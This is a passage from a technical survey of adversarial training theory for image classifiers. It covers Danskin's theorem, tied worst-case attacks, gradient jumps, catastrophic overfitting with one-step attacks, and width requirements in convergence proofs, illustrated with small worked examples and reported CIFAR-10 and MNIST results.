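ResNet-18 networks trained on all ten labels of MNIST or CIFAR-10 were more accurate under PGD attacks than networks trained on two groups of those labels (odd and even digits for MNIST, five classes against five for CIFAR-10). This agrees with the theory, although ten labels also give a network more information in other ways.

### Directions without data

A network's random starting weights can also leave it vulnerable to adversarial changes after training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) assumes that all training inputs lie on a linear subspace of dimension d₀ < d. Every update to a hidden unit's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace too. The part of the weight vector orthogonal to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value,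 and an attacker can move the input in those orthogonal directions.

They train only the first layer, with starting weights of variance 1/d and output weights of ±1/√m. With high probability, the part of the input gradient orthogonal to the subspace has length at least

√(s(1 − d₀/d)/2)

where s is the share of units that are on. With s = 1/2 and d₀ = d/2, this is 0.35. A linear estimate then says that a step of about 3|f(x)| cancels the output, while an input with entries of size 1 has length √d.

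A second theorem uses the estimate to show that a perturbation along a single direction, orthogonal to the data, can flip the prediction at any input on the subspace. If d − d₀ is a fixed fraction of d and enough suitable units are active, the perturbation needs a length of at most a constant times |f(x)|. However, the theorem requires d − d₀ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units for MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to their proof technique.

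Smaller initial weights reduce the problem. Lowering their variance from 1/d to 1/(2d²) limits the orthogonal gradient to 1/√d, and a penalty on the squared weights shrinks that gradient at every step. In experiments with three-layer networks on the projected MNIST images, smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance an unrestricted attack had to move the input, but made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace.

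This weakness does not come from the margin problem, because at a stationary point every w_j is a sum of training inputs and so has no part orthogonal to those inputs. Smorodinsky and colleagues, discussed below, list the result among cases where the limit itself is vulnerable, but the leftover starting weights become negligible relative to the rest as training continues. Real images also lie only roughly on a subspace. For MNIST, 153 directions carry 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% lets training change the weights in the other directions.

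### An activation that keeps clusters apart

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation and kept essentially the same clustered data. Their polynomial ReLU replaces max(w·x, 0) with

max(w·x, 0)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine between w and x, so a unit responds much less to inputs that it matches poorly. With p = 1 it is the ordinary ReLU.

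When the centres are scaled to length 1, a classifier whose ReLU units align with the average centre of each class fails against attacks of radius about 1/√k. When p ≥ 2, a classifier with one polynomial unit per centre withstands attacks up to a radius of about √2/2, which is half the distance between two centres.

The next table shows the outputs for ten orthogonal clusters, five in each class, when the attacker starts from the positive centre μ_1. The prediction is wrong when the output is below zero. We include separate ReLU units without biases to distinguish the effect of separation from that of the polynomial.

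| Attack | Length | Averaged ReLU | Separate ReLU | Separate, p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 against each positive centre and towards each negative one | 0.32 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 towards each negative centre | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Halfway to one negative centre | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even when the clusters are separated, five contributions of 0.2 still cancel the correct one. Cubing reduces each 0.2 to 0.008, so together they no longer cancel it. The negative biases in Vardi and Frei's robust networks also suppress small contributions.

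The activation also changes which solution has the better margin in weight space. Suppose a class has five clusters and each must produce an output of 1. With balanced layers, one unit aligned with the clusters' average adds 5^(p/2) to ½‖W‖², while five separate units together add 5. The single unit adds less at p = 1 (2.2), the same at p = 2, and more at p = 3 (11.2). A preference for small weights therefore favours averaging with ordinary ReLUs (p = 1) and separate units when p exceeds 2.

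Early training supports the same conclusion. When the weights start small, the units first change direction and only later grow. Each centre pulls on a unit in proportion to the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine between them. Suppose a positive unit has cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with two positive centres, a ratio of 1.2. With p = 1, the centres pull equally, which evens out the cosines. With p = 3, the pulls have a ratio of 1.44, so the unit turns further towards the nearer centre.

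Min and Vidal proved part of this picture in 2024 and conjectured the outcome of training. Their 2025 paper, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proves the conjecture for p > 2 on mixtures of Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1. It shows that the best possible robust radius is √2/2, where any classifier errs with probability at least the smaller class's share of the clusters. It also proves that gradient flow without adversarial examples finds a network whose robust radius approaches √2/2 as the noise shrinks.

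The theorem assumes the squared loss and an equal number of examples from each cluster. The starting weights must be tiny, and each centre needs a unit of the right sign that starts clearly closer to that centre than to the others in its class. With ten clusters and a noise level of 0.1, the required starting scale is about 10⁻⁸⁰ if the hidden constants are 1. Ordinary random starts do not meet the condition on the units, because in high dimension a random vector is almost equally far from all the centres. Gradient descent from random starts still found robust classifiers in the paper's experiments.

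The activation is the decisive assumption. Small initial weights alone do not make ordinary ReLU networks robust, since Li and colleagues also use them and still obtain averaging. In a simulation with twelve positive and eight negative clusters, Min and Vidal found that a ReLU network, a deeper network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all fell well short of the best radius, while the polynomial network with p = 3 came close to it. Small initial weights still matter for the polynomial network, because large ones leave the weakness that Melamed and colleagues describe.

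The explanation is less clear on real data. In the 2024 experiments, networks with larger p were more robust when classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, and slightly more accurate on clean images. But their units did not learn individual digits, so the theorem's exact mechanism cannot explain the gain.

### An optimal limit that training approaches slowly

Even when the limit is robust, training may take very long to get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study the smallest interesting case:

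f(x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0)

The training examples are x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and the loss is exp(−y f(x)). The decision boundary x = 0 gives the largest possible robustness margin, which is 1. Once the average loss falls below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with this boundary. Gradient descent with a fixed step size η ≤ 0.5 has the same limit, but for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, the gap to the largest margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

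The reason is easy to follow once each unit is on only for its own example. Every step then adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ never changes. Their sum u = w₁ + b₁ grows by η exp(−u) per step, which gives u ≈ ln(ηt). The second unit behaves in the same way with signs reversed. The boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The numerator tends to a constant set by the starting weights, which is almost never zero, and the denominator grows like ln t.

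If the gap is C/ln t, halving it means doubling ln t, which squares the number of steps. A gap reached after a thousand steps is halved after a million steps in total, and halved again after 10¹².

With η = 0.3, w₁ = 2.85, w₂ = −0.25 and zero biases, the boundary starts at exactly 0 because both biases are zero, but the unequal weights soon move it away. By the formulas above, it reaches about 0.21 after a hundred steps, then slowly moves back toward 0, to 0.17 after a thousand steps, 0.09 after a million and 0.05 after 10¹². For initial values in this range, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that x* is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)), which is about 0.01 after a million steps.

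They also ran 10,000 simulations with η = 0.05, zero biases and random weights. Only 2,368 runs reached a loss below 0.5, because both weights had to start with the right sign. In all of these runs, the numerator settled close to its predicted limit, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10% of the successful runs, that limit is at least 1, and reducing the gap to 0.01 would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. The simulations support the formula for the boundary, although no run could last that many steps.

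Smorodinsky and colleagues infer that larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics can arise in a part of them. Linear classifiers provide some support, since their margins also converge at a rate of 1/ln t. But a slow part need not determine the whole network's robustness, because other units or training examples may determine the boundary near the points that matter. The slow convergence may also have only a modest practical effect, since the network in the example above has 83% of the best margin after a thousand steps and 91% after a million.

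The rate also depends on the training method. For linear classifiers, gradient descent that increases its step size as the loss falls closes the gap at a rate of 1/t, and a method that also rescales the weights closes it exponentially fast. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could overshoot in a ReLU network or switch units off permanently. In their experiments, however, Vardi and colleagues raised the step size by 10% every 100 steps and reached losses below 10⁻³⁰. With the squared loss, the weights don't need to keep growing. In Min and Vidal's 2025 theorem, gradient flow comes close to the robust classifier in a time that grows only logarithmically as the noise level shrinks.

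## The gradient that adversarial training follows

Adversarial training lowers the loss at attacked inputs, so it favors robust solutions in a way that ordinary training does not. Each update treats the attacked input as fixed, even though changing the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about functions defined by a maximum, justifies ignoring this dependence.

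### Danskin's theorem

For one training example, write g(W, δ) = ℓ(f(W, x + δ), y), and let φ(W) be the highest value of g over all allowed perturbations δ. The theorem, as Mądry and colleagues state it, has two conditions:

- The set of allowed perturbations is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- For every δ, g is differentiable in W, and its weight gradient is continuous in W and δ together.

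Then φ has a slope in every direction h:

φ′(W; h) = max over all worst attacks δ* of h · ∇_W g(W, δ*)

If there is only one worst attack, φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇_W g(W, δ*), exactly what the training loop computes.

If the old attack δ* stays fixed while the weights change, its loss never exceeds φ and equals φ at the current weights. Two functions that touch this way have the same slope at that point if both are differentiable there. The change in the attack therefore has no first-order effect on φ.

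ReLU networks violate the second condition, because the weight gradient jumps when a unit switches. The maximum can lie exactly on one of these kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will not meet them because they have measure zero, but an attack's end point is not random. In the two-unit network from the first section, the worst input at ρ = 0.4 is (0.8, 0.8), where the first unit's pre-activation is zero. The true gradient of the lowest output with respect to the first row of W_1 is (0.8, 0.8), found by solving for the worst input at slightly different weights. The usual software convention sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 and returns (0, 0), so an update would leave that row unchanged. A slope of 1 would return (2.4, 2.4). Smooth units avoid this problem.

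### When several attacks are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also stated, as a corollary, that if the weight gradient at any worst-case attack is not zero, a small step against it lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample in which the step raises the robust loss at any learning rate.

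The original proof shows that φ rises at a rate of at least ‖v‖² along the gradient v. Its mistake is to infer that φ must therefore fall along −v. That inference holds if φ is differentiable, but when several attacks tie for the highest loss, φ can have a kink and rise in both directions.

Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives an example with one weight. The loss is g(w, δ) = wδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss, its maximum over δ, is φ(w) = |w|. At w = 0, every δ maximizes the loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a gradient descent step of size η then moves w to −η, which raises the robust loss from 0 to η.

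No direction could have helped in that example, because w = 0 is already the minimum. With two weights, an update can raise φ even where a different update would lower it. Suppose two tied attacks have weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), so that φ = w₁ + 2|w₂| near w = 0. A gradient step on the first attack moves the weights from 0 to (−η, −2η), which raises φ from 0 to 3η. This happens whenever the gradients of two tied attacks are more than 90 degrees apart.

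Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes DDi as computing several attacks on each batch and combining their gradients, with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, to approximate the direction of steepest descent. For two tied attacks, the right combination of their gradients is the shortest one. In the example it is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers φ by η.

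On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, and more stably, in networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation. Ordinary PGD training still did better with ReLUs and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this. Their collaborator Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

The two-weight example suggests one reason. After the harmful step to (−η, −2η), the second attack is the only worst-case attack. A gradient step on that attack's loss then leads to (−2η, 0), the same point that two steps of DDi would have reached. So an update that raises the robust loss can be the first of two steps that together lower it.

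Exact ties are rare at arbitrary weights, but minimising a maximum tends to lead towards them, as |w| illustrates. Near-ties are common. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* plots attacks on one example from different starting points, and they end clearly apart but with similar losses. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that there can be infinitely many worst attacks if the loss only counts errors and ρ is larger than the distance to the decision boundary. The theory in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) assumes a unique worst attack for every model and example, and leaves ties to future work.

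### When the attack is only approximate

Danskin's theorem requires a global maximum of the loss, but PGD finds local maxima. Mądry and colleagues respond that one can shrink the perturbation set until the attack PGD found is the maximum within it. The theorem then applies only to an attacker confined to that smaller set, and implies little about the rest of the original set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, and defends adversarial training on its practical results.

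An attack that is nearly as strong as the worst one can still give a gradient with the opposite sign. In the one-weight example at w = 0.01, the loss under the attack δ = −1 is only 0.02 below the maximum, but its gradient is −1 instead of 1. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem for sets of approximate maximisers instead of exact ones.

### A gradient that jumps as the weights move

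Even with exact attacks, the gradient of the robust loss can change abruptly from one update to the next. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, assume that the loss on a fixed input is smooth. Its weight gradient changes by at most L_WW per unit of movement in the weights, and by at most L_Wx per unit of movement in the input. Then for any two weight settings W and V,

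‖∇L_rob(W) − ∇L_rob(V)‖ ≤ L_WW ‖W − V‖ + 2ρ L_Wx

The proof first changes the weights from W to V while keeping the attacked input fixed, and then replaces the worst input for W with the worst input for V. Both inputs lie within ρ of x, so they are at most 2ρ apart. The term from this second step does not shrink as V approaches W.

A linear classifier with a single weight shows the jump. Liu and colleagues take the input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + exp(wx)), which corresponds to the label −1. By the closed form for linear classifiers, the robust loss is ln(1 + exp(w + ρ|w|)). When w crosses zero from below, the worst input jumps from 1 − ρ to 1 + ρ, and the slope of the robust loss jumps with it:

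| ρ | Slope just below w = 0 | Slope just above w = 0 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

At w = 0, L_Wx is 1/2, so the jump equals 2ρL_Wx and the bound is exact. In a linear classifier with many weights under the maximum norm, the gradient also jumps in each coordinate whose weight changes sign.

At ρ = 1.2 the minimum is at w = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimum is also at zero for linear classifiers with three or more classes when ρ is large enough. Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle at zero. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 0.01 to about −0.10, then rises by about 0.01 per step until it crosses zero and jumps back to a negative value. The gradient does not shrink near the minimum, since its size is always 0.1 or 1.1.

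Liu and colleagues show that after many steps of stochastic gradient descent with a suitable step size, the probability that the gradient's size exceeds γρL_Wx is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4) for γ ≥ 2. This bound is 33% at γ = 4 and 5% at γ = 10. Because it is an upper limit, it shows only that the usual proof of convergence no longer works, not that gradients stay large. For ReLU networks, the bound on the gradient's change has two more constants to account for the network's own kinks.

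Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. In the last 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training, but in adversarial training it remained substantial and grew with ρ. Early in training, however, a large ρ gave small gradients, and the weights hardly moved from their initial values. They also shifted the trained weights slightly in two opposite directions and compared the attacks computed at each point. Along a random direction the attacks were almost the same, but along the direction of greatest curvature they differed strongly and the robust error rose sharply. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* also found that gradients were larger and more variable in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

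To ease training, Liu and colleagues start with ρ = 0 and raise it gradually to its target. The table gives the error under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with ρ = 0.4 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Constant ρ | ρ raised linearly |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-18, ensemble of three | 50.3% | 49.7% |

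The ensemble comes from restarting the schedule twice and storing the network at the end of each period. The ensemble accounts for most of the improvement, while the warm-up adds 0.4 to 1.6 points. The warm-up helped VGG more on clean images, where the error fell from 28.3% to 23.6%.

### When the worst attack moves smoothly

The bound of Liu and colleagues allows the worst attack to jump across the whole perturbation set however little the weights move. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, object that the attack depends on the weights and may follow them smoothly. If the worst input moves by at most C per unit of movement in the weights, the same proof gives

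‖∇L_rob(W) − ∇L_rob(V)‖ ≤ (L_WW + C L_Wx) ‖W − V‖

and the robust loss is smooth. Whether a finite C exists depends on the norm that limits the attack.

For a linear classifier under the Euclidean norm, the worst perturbation has length ρ and points along w or against it, so it turns smoothly with w. Kanai and colleagues prove that it moves by at most C = ρ/w_min times the change in w, as long as ‖w‖ stays above w_min > 0. Under the maximum norm, the worst perturbation is at a corner of a box and stays there until a weight changes sign, when it jumps to another corner. With ρ = 0.25, changing w from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) moves the Euclidean perturbation by 0.005 and the maximum-norm perturbation by 0.5.

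They prove local versions for neural networks. If the worst input lies strictly inside the perturbation set, and the loss curves downwards around it in every direction with curvature at least c, then the worst input moves smoothly with the weights and C is at most L_Wx/c. A similar condition works when the worst input lies on the boundary of a Euclidean ball. The proof does not extend to the boundary of a maximum-norm ball, because the maximum norm is not twice differentiable.

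The resulting bound on how fast the weight gradient can change contains the constant L_Wx²/c. Flattening the loss in the input, a common aim of defences, lowers c and so raises the bound. Kanai and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training even where the robust loss is smooth.

The smoothness fails when the loss has several local maxima and the worst attack switches between them as the weights change. It can also fail when training uses PGD instead of the exact maximum, because the sign function in each PGD step is discontinuous. Kanai and colleagues attribute this failure to PGD's projection, but that projection is clipping, which is continuous.

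To address this, they use EntropySGD, an optimiser that replaces the loss with a smoothed version computed over nearby weights. They prove that the smoothed version is smooth even when the original loss is not. On CIFAR-10, EntropySGD raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, from 48.0% to 49.2%. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.1% to 59.1%. Accuracy on attacked training images fell on CIFAR-10, so part of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than easier optimisation.

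### Attacks on a few pixels

The jumps can be much larger when the attacker may change only a few pixels but can change them completely. Two such attacks can alter entirely different parts of the image. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) compares the limits commonly used on CIFAR-10, where each colour value lies between 0 and 1. These limits determine the greatest possible distance between two attacks on the same image.

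| Limit on the attack | Largest Euclidean distance between two attacks |
|---|---|
| Euclidean length 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Each value changes by at most 8/255 | 3.5 |
| Absolute changes add up to at most 24 | 6.9 |
| At most 360 values change (120 pixels) | 26.8 |

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound like that of Liu and colleagues, with this distance in place of 2ρ and an added constant. The constant remains even without an attack, when the loss is smooth under their assumptions, so only the distance term reflects the attack's effect. In their measurements, the robust loss had far greater curvature in the weights for sparse attacks than for the other three types, even when the attacker could change only one pixel.

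### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step attacks takes much less computation than training on PGD, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes accurate on one-step attacks and loses its robustness to stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues saw this in 2017, when a wide network trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD.

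A network trained with FGSM can lose its robustness late in training. In results that Cevher presents, one such network had 42.6% accuracy under ten steps of PGD at its best checkpoint and 1.5% at the end of training, while its accuracy under FGSM was 94% both times. Zhong and colleagues say the drop takes only a few updates under the usual norms.

A margin that bends inside the attack radius is enough to produce this. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step that the attack has travelled, and suppose that the margin along the way is

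1 − 4t + 10 max(t − 0.5, 0)

The slope at t = 0 predicts a margin of −3 at the end of the step, but the actual margin is 2, which is higher than on the clean input. Halfway along the step the margin is −1, so PGD with shorter steps succeeds where FGSM fails. The logistic loss is 0.13 at the FGSM input and 1.31 at the halfway point, so training on the FGSM input provides little correction and misses the error at the halfway point. The training loop does not differentiate through the attack, so its updates are not directed at creating such a bend, but nothing in the training data removes a bend once it has formed.

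In this example the attack's direction is right and its length is wrong. Zhong and colleagues cite this explanation for the usual norms, and find a different one for sparse attacks. They trained a network on one-step sparse attacks and then applied only a fraction of each perturbation:

| Fraction of the perturbation applied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 77.5% |
| 0.2 | 69.1% |
| 0.4 | 80.4% |
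| 1 | 90.4% |

Scaling the one-step perturbation to any fraction of its length does not reduce the accuracy much, but a strong combination of sparse attacks that can change 20 pixels reduces it to 0.0%. The one-step attack chose the wrong pixels, so rescaling its perturbation could not make it effective.

### Local linearity and its penalties

A one-step attack is reliable if the loss is nearly linear in the input across the perturbation set. The local linearity error measures the largest deviation:

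γ(ρ, x) = max over δ within ρ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇_x ℓ(x) · δ|

When the perturbation's maximum norm is at most ρ, the linear approximation of the loss rises by at most ρ‖∇_x ℓ‖₁, and the FGSM perturbation achieves this rise. If the approximation is off by at most γ for every allowed perturbation, the loss at the FGSM input is at least ℓ(x) + ρ‖∇_x ℓ‖₁ − γ, and the worst loss is at most ℓ(x) + ρ‖∇_x ℓ‖₁ + γ. The loss at the FGSM input is therefore within 2γ of the maximum.

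Training can penalise γ directly, but this requires an inner search for the worst δ. Two other penalties take less computation and compare the input gradients at two points. Gradient alignment adds 1 minus the cosine between the gradients at x and at a random point of the perturbation set. A curvature penalty adds ‖∇_x ℓ(x + hz) − ∇_x ℓ(x)‖², where h is a step length and z is usually close to the attack's direction.

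The two-unit network at x = (1, 0.4) shows how differently they respond. We use −f as the loss and set ρ = 0.4 so that the first unit switches off in one corner of the perturbation set.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Local linearity error | 0.6 |
| Gradient alignment penalty, averaged over random points | 0.02 |
| Curvature penalty towards the FGSM input, h = 0.4 | 18 |
| Curvature penalty towards the FGSM input, h = 0.2 | 0 |

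The gradients on the two sides of the kink are 72 degrees apart, but only 3% of the perturbation set lies beyond it, so random points rarely fall there. The curvature penalty compares gradients along the right direction, but it doesn't detect the kink if the step h is too short to cross it.

Gradient alignment can still work well enough in practice. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, a network trained with it at ρ = 8/255 under the maximum norm did not overfit catastrophically. They found both gradient alignment and adaptive step sizes ineffective or insufficient against sparse attacks. They instead smooth the loss as a function of the weights, using soft labels and a mix of the clean and robust losses. Soft labels give some probability to the wrong classes, which lowers the Lipschitz constant of the robust loss. Giving the robust loss a share α of the mix multiplies the distance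 term in their bound by α.

| One-step training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under sparse attacks |
|---|---|
| Attacked examples only | 0.0% |
| Mixed loss | 2.6% |
| Soft labels from earlier predictions | 29.3% |
| TRADES, which combines both ideas | 31.0% |
| TRADES, soft labels from earlier predictions and random noise | 63.0% |

The full combination trains in 50 minutes. TRADES with 20-step attacks and the same additions takes more than five hours and reaches 65.5%. The ranking of the additions does not closely follow the theory. Soft labels help far more than the mixed loss, even though the mixed loss reduces the bound on the gradient's jumps and soft labels leave it unchanged.

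### Low sensitivity and misleading gradients

A network can resist a gradient-based attack because its output changes little near x, or because its gradient misleads the attack about which direction raises the loss. The upper bound ℓ(x) + ρ‖∇_x ℓ‖₁ + γ distinguishes these cases, since low sensitivity requires both a small gradient and a small γ. If only the gradient is small, the loss may still rise steeply a little further from x.

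Scaling up a network's output can make the gradient vanish without changing any prediction. Multiplying the output of the two-unit network by 1,000 raises the margin at x = (1, 0.4) to 400 and shrinks the gradient of the logistic loss there by a factor of about 10¹⁷⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient becomes exactly zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow, although the same small perturbation would still change the class.

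An attack computed on one network can show that another network's gradients are misleading. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.1% accuracy on FGSM examples computed from its own gradient, but 53.7% on those computed from the gradient of an ordinarily trained network. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who does not, so the network's own gradient must have been misleading.

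Attacks that use no gradients are another way to check whether the gradients are informative. Liu and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. On their CIFAR-10 networks it caused fewer errors than AutoPGD, as expected if the gradients are informative. On MNIST with constant ρ it caused more, 19.6% against 15.2%, so part of those networks' apparent robustness came from gradients that did not lead to the worst inputs.

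An attack that maximises the loss can also fail to change the prediction, even when another attack would change it. Cevher compares two attacks on an image with four possible classes. One leaves the correct class with probability 0.49 and a wrong class with 0.51. The other leaves the correct class with 0.26 and each wrong class with 0.25 or less. The second has the higher loss, 1.35 against 0.71, but only the first changes the prediction. Maximising the gap between a wrong class and the correct one avoids this problem.

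Proving that sensitivity is low requires an upper bound that holds over the whole perturbation set, such as one computed from the range of each unit's pre-activation. Failed attacks don't provide such a bound, however many there are.

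## Convergence guarantees for wide networks

The usual proof that gradient descent converges does not apply to adversarial training, because the gradient of the robust loss can jump as the weights change. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by treating the training loop as a repeated game. In each round, the attack uses the current weights to choose one perturbed copy of every training example, which fixes a loss function for that round. Gradient descent then takes one step on that loss. Online learning, the theory of such games, compares the average loss over all rounds with that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. It lets the losses change arbitrarily between rounds but normally requires each to be convex in the weights. For a wide network close to its starting weights, each loss is almost convex because the network is nearly linear in its weights.

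### The distance argument

Let W* be the network with the lowest robust loss in the permitted region, where each weight matrix stays within R/√m of its start. The proof tracks the distance from the current weights W(t) to W*. It relies on the near-convexity inequality from the section on the weight gradient, which holds for all inputs x on the unit sphere at once:

ℓ(f(W*, x), y) ≥ ℓ(f(W(t), x), y) + ⟨∇_W ℓ(f(W(t), x), y), W* − W(t)⟩ − e

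The error e is at most of order R^(4/3) H^(5/2) √(log m) / m^(1/6), which tends to zero as the network widens. The attacked examples are x_i′, L_sur(W(t)) is the average loss on them (the surrogate loss), and g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.

1. After a step of size η, Gao and colleagues project the weights back into the region. Since the region is convex and contains W*, the projection cannot increase the distance to W*. Expanding the square gives ‖W(t+1) − W*‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² + 2η⟨g, W* − W(t)⟩ + η²‖g‖².
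2. Near-convexity, averaged over the attacked examples, bounds the inner product: ⟨g, W* − W(t)⟩ ≤ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(W*, x_i′), y_i) − L_sur(W(t)) + e.
3. Each x_i′ lies in the perturbation set of x_i, so the loss of W* there is at most its worst loss on that set. The average loss of W* is therefore at most L_rob(W*).
4. Together, ‖W(t+1) − W*‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² − 2η(L_sur(W(t)) − L_rob(W*) − e) + η²‖g‖².

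As long as the surrogate loss is clearly above L_rob(W*), every step brings the weights closer to W*. This cannot go on forever, because a distance cannot become negative. If the initial distance is D and no gradient is longer than G, adding up T steps gives

average of L_sur(W(t)) − L_rob(W*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + e + ηG²/2

The attack never has to be continuous in the weights, or even any good. It only has to stay within the perturbation sets.

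The one-weight classifier from the previous section shows why jumps in the gradient do no harm here. With ρ = 1.2 and steps of 0.1, its weight never settles at the best value, 0. But the model is linear, so e = 0, and G is about 1.1. The bound therefore limits the long-run average excess loss to about 0.06. The actual excess never rises above about 0.011, and smaller steps reduce it further.

### Two theorems and their widths

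For the deep ReLU network of the first section, Gao and colleagues obtain the following theorem. The loss must be smooth and convex in the output with bounded slope, all clean and attacked inputs must have length 1, and R must be at least a constant. If the width is at least of order

R⁹ H¹⁶ / ε⁷

and at least of order d², then with high probability the surrogate loss comes within ε of L_rob(W*) at some step. The step size is of order ε/(mH²), and the number of steps is of order R²H²/ε².

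For H = 3, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, with all constants set to 1, the formulas give a realistic 90,000 steps but an unrealistic width of about 4 × 10²³, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ trained weights. The required width is even larger, because the width formula absorbs a logarithm that is still large at this size. The condition behind the formula, m ≥ R⁸H¹⁵(ln m)³/ε⁶, gives about 3 × 10²⁶. The proof also takes R/√m as the distance to W*, which is the limit for a single layer. Over H layers the distance can be √H times as large, which raises the exponent of H from 15 to 18 and the width to about 10²⁸.

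The second theorem uses smooth units, which need far less width. It covers networks with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with fixed output signs a_r. The units start in pairs with equal weights and opposite signs, so the output is initially zero for every input. R now bounds the combined movement of all weights. Because the gradient with respect to the weights has a Lipschitz constant of order 1/√m, the error in the near-convexity inequality is only of order ‖W* − W‖²/√m. A width of order R⁴/ε² is enough, which is about one million at R = 10 and ε = 0.1. The step size η is of order ε, and the number of steps is of order √m/η, or about 10,000 in this example.

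This theorem needs no projection, because the weights can leave the ball of radius 3R around their starting point only if the surrogate loss came within ε of L_rob(W*) at some earlier step. W* lies within R of the start, so when the weights leave the ball, their squared distance to W* has grown from at most R² to at least 4R². The near-convexity error can multiply this squared distance by at most about e ≈ 2.7 over the whole run, and the remaining growth is possible only if the loss had already come that close. Gao and colleagues believe that smooth units would make the projection unnecessary in deep networks too.

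### A robust network near the start

Both theorems compare training with W*, so they guarantee little if W* itself has a high robust loss. Gao and colleagues therefore assume that, for every ε, the function space of the neural tangent kernel contains a function within ε of the correct label on every perturbation set. This space consists of weighted sums of terms K(x, x_k) and the limits of such sums. These are the functions that an infinitely wide lazy network can learn. Under this assumption, a two-layer network with smooth units has weights within some radius R that give a robust loss below ε, if its width is of order R⁴/ε². R depends on the data, the perturbation sets and ε, but the theorem gives no formula for it.

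They verify the assumption for one activation, the squared ReLU max(u, 0)². With this activation, every function in the kernel's space satisfies f(−x) = f(x), so the perturbation sets of one class must also avoid the mirror images of the other class's sets. The resulting width is of order ε^(−(d+1)) log(1/ε), which is more than 10⁷⁸⁵ for MNIST images and ε = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues removed this exponential dependence on d in 2020, and did so for ordinary ReLUs without projection. Their network has one hidden layer with random biases. The starting weights have variance 1/m, the fixed output weights are ±m^(−1/3), and training changes only the hidden weights. Inputs have length 1, with a last coordinate of 1/2. The main assumption concerns the data: any two training examples lie at least s apart, with s > 2ρ. If γ is positive and at most s(s − 2ρ), the theorem guarantees that

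- a width m polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ) is enough;
- adversarial training runs for T steps of order R²/ε², where R is polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ);
- with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))), the surrogate loss is at most ε at some step.

### Linear on every input at once

The first half of their proof replaces the network by a version that is exactly linear in its weights:

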